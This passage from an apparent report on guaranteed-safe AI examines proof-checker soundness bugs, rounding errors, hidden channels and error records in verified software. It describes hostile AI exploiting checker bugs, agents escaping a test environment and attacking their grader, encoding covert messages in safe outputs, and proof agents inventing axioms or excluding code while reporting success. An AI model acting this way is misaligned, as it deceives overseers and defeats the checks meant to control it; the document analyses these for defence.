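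Software around the kernel may also have to be trusted. Some Lean proofs run a calculation and accept the answer instead of proving each step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this extends trust from the kernel to the entire compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Even a compiled program with a proof depends on the *runtime*, the support code that manages its memory. In *log who watches the watchers* (April 2026), kirancodes reported a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

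Somebody also has to connect the mathematical object in the proof to the program that runs. The recent proofs about compiled code don't require trust in a compiler, but they still need an accurate description of the processor. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points out that formal proofs gave no protection against the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, because the processors did things that the models of them left out.

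### A prover that looks for mistakes

A hostile AI makes a rare bug in the checker much more dangerous. Suppose a checker accepts one in a trillion of the invalid certificates that arise by accident. An honest AI that submits a million of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting at least one accepted. A hostile AI could study the checker's code and submit only the certificates most likely to pass. If that raised the acceptance rate to one in a million, it would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted in a million attempts.

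The risk budget for the battery controller included a one in 100,000 chance of a faulty checker or a mismatched system. If a hostile AI searching for flaws raised that chance to one in ten, the total risk would rise from about 1.1% to 11%, and about 90% of it would come from the checker or a mismatch. These would then be the assurance bottleneck, unless the AI was even better at finding gaps in the model or the specification.

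Hardly anyone argues that the checker is the main constraint, though. Rute (2025) asked Lean's developers for a tool for adversarial settings, where one party writes a theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. Ammann's 2026 plan mentions the problem only as a qualification, saying that stored theorems will be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) rejects the more sceptical view that Lean checks show little because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems exploit flaws in their tests. It still advises people to ask several questions before they rely on an AI-written proof, starting with whether the formal statement is the intended one.

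Evidence on whether AI systems attack the programs that check their work is mixed. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim note that the agents first attacked the program that graded their work. However, OpenAI had set them hacking tasks and switched off the usual safeguards. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls the fear of AI agents secretly exploiting Lean "theoretical", having never seen one try without being asked. Breitner's experience is reassuring about current models, but guaranteed-safe AI should also work when the AI is hostile.

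### The soundness bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the false proof used two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier, but the version that accepted the proof was out of date. Lean's developers published a kernel fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

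People using AI found several more bugs that summer, which Lean's release notes and de Moura's article describe.

| Fixed in 2026 | Location | Found by | What happened with a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended check for untrusted proofs still worked |
| 28 July | Kernel | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An old version of nanoda accepted the false proof |
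| By 1 August | Kernel (several bugs) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a cybersecurity AI | Nanoda caught all of them |
| 14 September | Kernel | OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda caught both false proofs |
| 14 September | Kernel | OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 14 September | Runtime | OpenAI's internal models | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

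None of these accounts describes a genuine mathematical result that depended on a bug. According to Lean's September notes, the three flaws fixed that month require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. That is good news for most mathematicians, but the flaws do matter for a gatekeeper, because all its proofs come from an untrusted source.

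A false proof can also appear valid without the kernel wrongly accepting it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of a flaw in how it handled text. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

Other checkers have had similar problems. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for proof-carrying code inside an operating system, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Its developers compared it with an earlier, unverified checker by giving both checkers many altered certificates. When the unverified checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, they investigated by hand. This exposed several bugs in the unverified checker, including some that let a malformed certificate crash it.

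### Smaller, independent and verified checkers

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that kernels such as Lean's contain too much. Paulson prefers a half-century-old design in which only the code for a small set of inference rules can create a theorem, so the system does not have to store complete proofs. Lean stores them partly so that other programs can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. A small kernel does not guarantee soundness, and Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, a proof assistant of the kind Paulson favours.

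Two days after Paulson's article, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional kernel bugs that Selsam had found. The bugs came from a deliberate search rather than a real attack, but they are the kind of example Paulson had lacked.

Adding a second checker helps less than multiplying the error rates suggests. If each checker missed one invalid proof in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million. But a hostile AI can look for a single proof that exploits a different bug in each, as the false Collatz proof did. Two checkers may also have the same bug, as Lean and nanoda did with one of the bugs fixed in September.

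A stronger defence is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. It checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

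A bug in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche behave incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so one compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument partly circular. If the AI that wrote con-leche had been hostile, it might have used a bug in the official kernel to hide a flaw in the new one. People can reduce this risk by checking the proof with unrelated programs, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

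Independent checking becomes harder as proofs grow. Xena's post describes running out of memory while compiling Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Compilation succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and says that the current way of passing proofs to external checkers does not scale to such sizes. A grid operator might be able to run several checkers for hours before switching on a controller, but not before each order if the controller issues one every second.

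### When the computer rounds the numbers

A sound checker can accept a valid proof about a neural network that differs slightly from the one in use. Verifiers usually treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers store most of them as *floating-point* numbers, which have limited precision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that a certificate for the exact network may therefore not hold for the one that runs. Researchers have found inputs that violate certified properties when they account for rounding, and others have built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

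Even the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A controller that discharged the batteries only when the result was above one half would discharge them in the second case but not the first.

Verifiers normally work on a copy of the network in ONNX, a standard file format that does not specify the order of calculations. Processors that do many calculations in parallel may change that order from one run to the next, and software may choose a different algorithm for the same operation to save time. The conversion to ONNX is also largely manual and unverified.

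One remedy is to include a margin for rounding in the proof. In the earlier example, supply and demand push the frequency by at most w each second, and the frequency always stays within 10w of 50 hertz. If rounding adds an error of at most 0.001 hertz a second, the guarantee becomes 10(w + 0.001). With w at 0.05, the range widens from 0.5 to 0.51 hertz on either side, well within the 0.8-hertz limit. The hard part is proving that the error for a large network never exceeds 0.001, whatever sequence of operations the processor uses.

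Engineers could also convert the network to whole numbers, often of only 8 bits. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the totals fit in the available memory, but the converted network requires different verification methods. Cordeiro and colleagues report that software verifiers, which can analyse the code as it runs, struggle with the size and complexity of neural networks.

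Rounding can affect the checker too. Marabou, a widely used verifier for neural networks, can produce certificates, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another checker that uses exact arithmetic and is easier to verify, but it runs more slowly.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson argues that even if a proof describes a machine perfectly, nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one it describes. Its wiring might differ from the design, a transistor might be faulty, or someone might have added a backdoor.

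Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the system since it was certified. For the batteries, an engineer could compute a digital fingerprint of the certified program and sign it together with the certificate. A trusted chip would then start only a program with that fingerprint. Ammann suggests that hardware-enabled governance mechanisms such as flexHEG could do this, and agrees with Dickson that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

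This is a good answer to the worry that someone might swap or alter the program, but it is less complete for the hardware. Spectre and Meltdown affected genuine processors that nobody had tampered with, so those processors would have passed even a perfect authentication check. Finding such flaws requires a better model of the processor, so this part of Dickson's objection is a modelling problem.

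The certified gatekeeper must also control every route from the AI to the outside world. In the July 2026 breach, the agents escaped through a service for downloading software packages, the one component with limited internet access. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. A proof that the gatekeeper rejects dangerous orders would not help if the AI could reach the batteries through a maintenance connection.

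Companies may want to show a regulator that a certificate is valid without revealing the design it describes. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which both Ammann's reply and the 2026 plan mention, make this possible in principle, but they also add software that people must trust. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools for producing such proofs. Seven of the bugs could let someone prove something false, and developers fixed six of those seven.

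### Messages hidden in correct answers

A correct answer from the right machine may still carry a hidden message if the AI can choose among several acceptable answers. Suppose that each second the battery controller can safely choose any of 200 power levels or refuse. Its choice among these 201 options can convey up to 7.65 bits. Over a day, that adds up to about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, enough for a small computer program. An accomplice who measured the batteries' output could read the message even though every order was safe.

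Requiring a proof that the answer is unique, as Ammann suggests, cuts this to at most one bit per decision. If S(x) means that x solves the problem and meets the safety specification, the AI must prove:

S(x), and for every y, if S(y) then y = x

Most practical problems have several good answers, so the engineers would have to add a rule that selects one. For the batteries, they could require the smallest discharge, in whole megawatts, that keeps the grid safe. The AI would have to prove that its chosen discharge is safe in the world model and that every smaller one is unsafe. This is more work than proving one discharge safe, and the smallest safe discharge may not be the best one for the grid.

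Even at one bit per decision, a controller that could refuse at any second could send up to 86,400 bits a day, about an eighth as many as before. When a uniqueness proof is too difficult, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry. If the rules left four acceptable levels, for example, the AI would have five options including refusal, so the limit would be about 2.3 bits per decision.

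An AI could also hide a message in the proof certificate, because a theorem can have many different proofs and some run to millions of lines. The gatekeeper therefore has to keep the proof away from people and other AI systems, which makes independent checking harder.

### Are these ordinary engineering problems?

The opposing view is that checkers need careful engineering but do not limit what guaranteed-safe AI can achieve. De Moura describes the bug behind the false Collatz proof as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean included verified checkers less than three months after Kumar published that proof. Many users can share one checker, so making it reliable benefits all of them, whereas a new application usually needs its own world model and specification.

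A checker also has an unusually clear job, which is to accept only valid derivations from stated axioms. That job is easy to define mathematically, so it is possible to verify that a checker does it. According to Kang and Kim, the checker's soundness and the consistency of its axioms are mathematical claims that people can prove in another theory, but no proof can settle whether the specification captures what people mean by safety or whether the model matches the deployed system.

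This makes the opposing view convincing for the kernel and its axioms. It is weaker for the rest of the trusted base, because rounding, processor behaviour and unmonitored connections depend on the particular machine. But these are mostly questions about whether a model matches reality, so they are more a reason to think modelling is the constraint than to distrust proof checkers.

Fast repairs also help less when the AI is hostile. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of hearing about it, but Kumar had published the false proof three days earlier. Nobody can be sure who will find the next bug first. An operator that stores its certificates can recheck them after every fix and withdraw any that fail, but in three days a controller that acts every second would already have sent 259,200 orders.

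## Where errors were found in systems already verified

The risk budget for the battery controller used illustrative figures for the world model, the specification and the checker. Researchers have produced better evidence by searching for errors in systems that already had proofs. Verification researchers expect to find errors outside the proof. For example, *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls the trusted base "the main threat to validity" of a verified result.

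Each error can be assigned to a term of the budget. For software, the world model includes the proof's description of the hardware, the network and other programs. The third term covers a faulty checker or a mismatched system, including faults in code outside the proof.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some crash or the network loses messages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

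The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation of three verified systems. They also ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they checked for bugs reported in unverified systems.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the mostly unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The researchers found none in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers stay consistent, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

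The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the verified program's environment. Verdi's server treated the result of one network read as a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. It also erased its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another failure occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. This code ran out of memory when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not account for memory limits.

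These 11 bugs belong to the world-model term, and they can support either side of the dispute about modelling. Network and disk functions are far simpler than human behaviour, and skilled developers still misjudged them, which suggests that models of open environments will contain many more false assumptions. But the parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs were typically only a few hundred lines of code, which developers could test or verify. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs, though a grid operator cannot shrink the unverified part of the world in the same way.

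One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. If the request were a payment, the customer might pay twice. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar, which checked a condition immediately after establishing that it was true, so the check could never fail.

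The serious tool bugs were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. The worst was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. If the theorem prover crashed, this program reported success, even for code containing a false assertion. A gatekeeper could have the same weakness if it treated anything other than an explicit acceptance as approval.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, there is good reason to expect fewer errors in verified code. A mistake in the code is enough to make an unverified component violate its intended property, but a verified component does so only if a mistake in the specification or the tools also hides the one in the code.

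### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces do what the source code specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten others in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

The tool Csmith writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one compiler's version differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced a wrong program without any warning.

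In CompCert, six of the bugs that produced wrong code were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One made a comparison treat −1 as a huge positive number. These bugs belong to the third term of the budget, because the compiler people used included code outside the proof. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction stores a number in 16 bits, so the number cannot be lower than −32,768. The model left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. This was a world-model error, but it did no damage because the program that next processed the instruction rejected it.

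Csmith found bugs in every other compiler's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. It found none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered, even after six years of processor time. This contrast is probably the best evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

In 2017, most Wi-Fi networks used a security protocol called WPA2. In this protocol, a phone and a router first exchange four messages, called the *handshake*, to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret, and others had proved that the encryption method is secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed that an attacker could still read the traffic.

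The phone answers the third message with the fourth, then installs the new key and starts using it. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the router sends the third again and the phone installs the same key a second time. This resets the phone's packet counter. An attacker within range can cause this reset by blocking the fourth message.

The counter matters because the phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a *keystream*, a string of bits that depends on the key and the counter. Resetting the counter makes the phone use the same keystream twice. If P₁ and P₂ are two packets, K is the keystream and ⊕ means adding bits without carrying, the encrypted packets are:

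C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K

When the attacker combines C₁ and C₂, the two copies of K cancel, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An attacker who can guess P₁, which might be a standard greeting between two programs, can then calculate P₂ without learning the key itself.

The properties proved about the handshake still held during the attack, so the failure was in the specification. The proofs did not specify when a device should install the key. The encryption is secure only if the counter never repeats under the same key, and neither proof established that the combined system would ensure this. Vanhoef found the flaw while reading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code and wondering what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

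Researchers later built a formal model that allowed keys to be reinstalled and counters to repeat. They found the attacks in this model and proved that certain fixes prevent them. Formal methods could therefore have exposed the flaw, but only if somebody had thought to include key installation in the model.

### Timing leaks and a helicopter

seL4, the microkernel that took about 25 person-years to build and verify, separates programs so that one cannot read another's memory. They may still share a *cache*, a small fast memory inside the processor. When one program loads its own data into the cache, it can push out data belonging to another. The second program can then time its own reads and notice which ones have become slower. If the first program's choice of data depends on a password, the delays can reveal part of the password.

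seL4's original proof could not detect this because its model of the hardware did not include how long an operation takes. Two runs that differed only in their timing were identical in the model. A later proof that seL4 prevents information from leaking between programs also excluded timing. This gap belongs to the world-model term, and it is more serious than the missing limit in CompCert's model, because no later step rejects a slow read.

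The separation that seL4 does guarantee has survived a determined attack. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and used seL4 to isolate the parts that control flight. In 2015 a *red team*, professional attackers working for the programme, started with control of one part of the aircraft's computer system and had six weeks to take over the aircraft. They couldn't break out of that part or disrupt the flight controls.

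This is impressive because the attackers started inside the system, while a real attacker would first have had to break in. But the test only showed that the isolation between programs held. The red team did not test whether the helicopter's flight software would cope with bad weather, and a highly capable AI could mount a much stronger attack than people did in six weeks in 2015.

### Audits in 2026

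Recent audits have concentrated on cryptographic libraries, which were among the first verified programs in wide use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with one of them, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers twice found that a specification was wrong. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines for the code generated from verified code.

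Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops a newer library, libcrux, and Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), published the same day, described two wrong specifications and a false intermediate theorem. One specification was supposed to divide by 2 and round to the nearest whole number, which means adding 1 before dividing. It instead added 1,664, the right amount for another calculation nearby, and so turned 0 into 832.

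The program itself did this calculation correctly. Trying to prove that it met the faulty specification would have exposed the mistake, but the build settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it. The false theorem, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers would always fit into a single bit, went undetected in the same way, and the documentation listed its file as fully verified. These errors therefore belong partly to the specification term and partly to the third term, because nobody had run the relevant proofs.

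Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 flaws in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine let a counter return to zero and reuse old values, much as in the Wi-Fi attack. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, is in an open dispute with Cryspen, so the paper's harsher comments about the company deserve some caution. But both sides largely agree that most of the bugs are in unverified code. The paper's share, about 69%, is almost the same as in the 2017 study, where 11 of 16 flaws were in the shim layer.

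Kobeissi compared these libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change.

### When AI writes the proofs

Errors have also been found in software with AI-written proofs. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a file compression program, with a theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In a later test described on kirancodes.me, Claude attacked a copy from which the author had removed every theorem, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. In about 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Besides the flaw in Lean's runtime, it found a crash in the unverified part that opens archives. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing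 several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which AI agents wrote and verified security software. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions it generated, but other checks still found defects. In a program for secure remote login, the agent put two items in the wrong order when calculating an encryption key. Every proof passed because the specification did not include the correct order. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, which was written independently. Published test examples exposed another error, an encoding rule that was right for the smallest version of an encryption method but wrong for the larger ones.

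AI also introduced a failure that the older studies did not report. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some conditions, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded pieces of code from verification instead. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system whose instructions prohibited cheating. An early version reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proofs for one library, but an audit found that 11 of those proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented and another 5 broke other parts of the library. The developers replaced the written rules with automatic checks wherever they could.

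Automatic checks work well against invented axioms, because a program can list the axioms a proof uses and reject any that people have not approved. They are less useful against a wrong specification. Philipp's agent usually wrote both the specification and the code, so it could make the same mistake in each.

AI can also find errors in the models that proofs depend on. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to its 8,725 processor instructions. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof would otherwise have assumed to be correct. This is encouraging for modelling, at least for systems that have a written standard.

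### The record by component

| Component | Errors found | Term of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered by a proof | No protocol bugs in the three distributed systems; no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle stages; no memory errors in lean-zip; no break-out in the HACMS test | None |
| Connections to the network and disk | 11 bugs in Verdi and Chapar | World model |
| Model of the processor | 2 bugs in CompCert; timing in seL4; 1 bug in the RISC-V model | World model |
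| Specification | 2 bugs in IronFleet and Chapar; the Wi-Fi handshake; 3 wrong specifications in libcrux; 2 defects in Philipp's software | Specification |
| Code outside the proof | 6 bugs in CompCert's front end; 9 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs; 1 crash in lean-zip | Checker or mismatch |
| Verification tools and their use | 3 bugs in tools for the distributed systems; 1 false theorem in libcrux; 16 faulty AI proofs | Checker or mismatch |

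In these cases the assurance bottleneck was the trusted base rather than the verified code. The table is much less reliable for ranking the components within that base. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their study cannot show that errors there are rarer. Counting errors also gives a crash that a restart fixes the same weight as a timing leak that exposes passwords.

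The record probably understates specification errors too. Investigators recognised most of them by comparing a specification with a published standard, an independent program or a definition experts already shared. If specification A for the batteries allows a million unnecessary disconnections, it may not contradict any standard. The error would become visible only when somebody objected to a particular case, perhaps after the power had gone off.

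Investigators also studied only a few systems, usually ones whose code they could read. Almost all were software, and even the helicopter test examined the aircraft's computers. There is no comparable record for open environments, because hardly anyone has issued a formal guarantee about one that later events could contradict.

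## Whether AI that proves well can also model and specify

AI now finds proofs that used to take experts years, but most errors in verified systems have been in specifications, models and unverified code. The two sides disagree most about whether the same AI can also write complete specifications and sound world models.

### More experts, or missing knowledge

Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would probably help with theorem proving, but saw much less evidence that it would soon be "disruptively helpful" with modelling and specification. Dickson used a common definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches human experts at any task. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain mapping, and are still far from a model that could support a proof about a virus or a chatbot. Adding thousands of AI systems that are only as good as those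 experts might not be enough to produce such a model. Dickson concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, AI far better than any expert, which would be too late for dangers that arrive before it.

Ammann expects AI to help with modelling much as coding assistants help programmers. An engineer would describe part of a grid, and the assistant would draft the equations, suggest changes to existing ones, and look for consequences likely to surprise the engineer. AI could also search the scientific literature for hypotheses that a model should include. Omohundro adds that every engineering discipline already has models and design rules, and that researchers have begun to write some of them in Lean. Ammann would have people audit the AI's work rather than fully automate modelling, because the AI's mistakes or sabotage could otherwise end up in the model.

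Dickson's argument from expert labour is too strong. Experts had also worked on software proofs for decades, and AI transformed that field without being superintelligent. The argument is more convincing where the obstacle is missing knowledge rather than labour. Suppose a model of a disease takes ten years to build, four for analysis and six for laboratory measurements. If AI made only the analysis 100 times faster, the project would still take 6.04 years.

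### Exact and inexact feedback

It is also easier for AI to learn to prove than to model or specify, because a checker gives an exact verdict on each proof, usually within minutes. Developers can use these verdicts for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year as developers adopted such training.

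Exact verdicts help even without training, because the AI can keep trying. If each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, and the checker identifies it.

Trying again is much less useful for specifications than for proofs. Suppose that 5% of an AI's candidate specifications are right, and that a test accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted candidates are right, and generating more candidates doesn't improve that proportion. Training on such a test could make this worse by teaching the AI to write wrong specifications that pass.

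Engineers can compare a world model with measurements, but the measurements may not cover the dangerous cases. Suppose the largest sudden loss of power in a grid's records is 0.9 gigawatts, and an AI writes two models of the grid. They are identical except that in the second, small generators supplying another 0.5 gigawatts disconnect at once if frequency falls faster than 0.2 hertz per second. With 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing 0.9 gigawatts makes frequency fall by only 0.19 hertz per second, so both models fit every record. After a loss of 1.5 gigawatts, the first predicts that frequency will reach 49.2 hertz in about 2.6 seconds, and the second predicts about 1.9. The records alone are not enough to choose between the models, but someone who knows how those generators work could choose, and so could an AI that had read their manuals.

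### Separate scores for code, specification and proof

Several benchmarks score AI separately on writing code, specifications and proofs for the same programming problems. *VERINA* (2025) contains 189 small problems in Lean, with examples of correct and incorrect outputs for testing each specification. Ye and colleagues (2026) published its first scores, which are now largely outdated. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) announces a much higher proof score for a system built by the company Harmonic.

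*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 harder problems from programming competitions and tested ten models on them. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried the proofs again with a newer model.

| Benchmark | Model | Code | Specification | Proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, first scores | OpenAI o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | Ye and colleagues |
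| VERINA, December 2025 | Aristotle | Supplied | Supplied | 96.8% | Shanker |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | Xie and colleagues |
| VeriContest, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Supplied | Supplied | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |

In the first and third rows, proof looks like the main obstacle, and that obstacle disappeared on both benchmarks within about a year. Claude proved all 1,325 theorems about the VeriContest programs in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Part of the improvement came from letting Claude revise rejected proofs, whereas GPT-5.5 had only one attempt. But the newer model was also better. On the original version of the task, Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs at the first attempt and 49 within ten.

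Serbanuta and colleagues did not repeat the specification task, so the 57% for GPT-5.5 may understate what newer models can do. They build the verifier they tested, and they say it is an open question how well it will work on customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. AI also still fails at some proofs. *AutoSpec* (2026) gave AI agents up to 100 tool calls to prove each property of real-world algorithms and found its benchmark "far from saturated".

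Aristotle's 96.8% score includes 23 problems that it settled by finding a counterexample, so the statement it had to prove was false in about one problem in eight.

### When the reference answer is wrong

An AI can score low on specification even when its specifications are good. CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in Lean, accepts an AI's specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to one written by a person. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed only one problem from start to finish. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran CLEVER on three newer AI systems and examined the failures.

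Over several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a reasonable specification for 159 of the 161 problems in CLEVER, but proved only 67 equivalent to the human-written ones. The main reason was that 80 of the human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings. A common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification might be meant to say that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest number. With "and", it also requires the list not to be empty, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

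In 13 other problems, the description was ambiguous, and the AI and the person interpreted it in different but defensible ways. Only the user could choose between the two readings, as with the request to remove duplicates from a list.

These results count against Dickson's prediction, since AI that isn't superintelligent specified these functions more reliably than the benchmark's human authors. The evidence is limited because each problem involves only one short function and AI agents judged which specifications were reasonable. However, Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable.

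The audit also shows that proving a program meets its specification does little to expose a weak specification. For 34 of the problems with flawed reference specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Claude succeeded more often when the flaw made the specification too permissive.

Tests can miss a specification's flaws too. A specification usually has a *precondition* P, which states the inputs a program must handle, and a *postcondition* Q, which relates each input to its output. For every input x and the program's output y, it requires:

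if P(x), then Q(x, y)

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, constructed a specification with a perfect postcondition Q and a precondition P that rejects every input in the test set. It scores perfectly on accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, yet a program could do anything on those inputs and still satisfy it. They recommend scoring P and Q separately. They also had GPT-5.6 write specifications for VERINA and CLEVER in four ways. On VERINA, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the specifications as well formed, but a well-formed specification can still describe the wrong program.

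### Specifications for real software

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked how much a specification helps when AI repairs real software. They gave 500 bug reports from open-source projects to Claude Opus 4.8. In one report, a plotting library cut off the top of some histograms. A correct specification for the repair requires the plot's limits to enclose every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

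The researchers used AI to write a formal specification for each bug, based on the known repair. They had other AI agents attack each specification and checked that it rejected the original faulty code. They then compared four conditions, using three verification tools.

| What the AI had | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | 85.0% |
| The bug report and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
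| The bug report and the location of the necessary changes | 88.2% |
| The bug report and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

Giving the AI a correct specification improved its results by about ten percentage points, only about three of which came from showing it where to make changes. The AI did not clearly benefit from writing its own specification. It could nearly always prove that its repair met that specification, so proof was not the obstacle.

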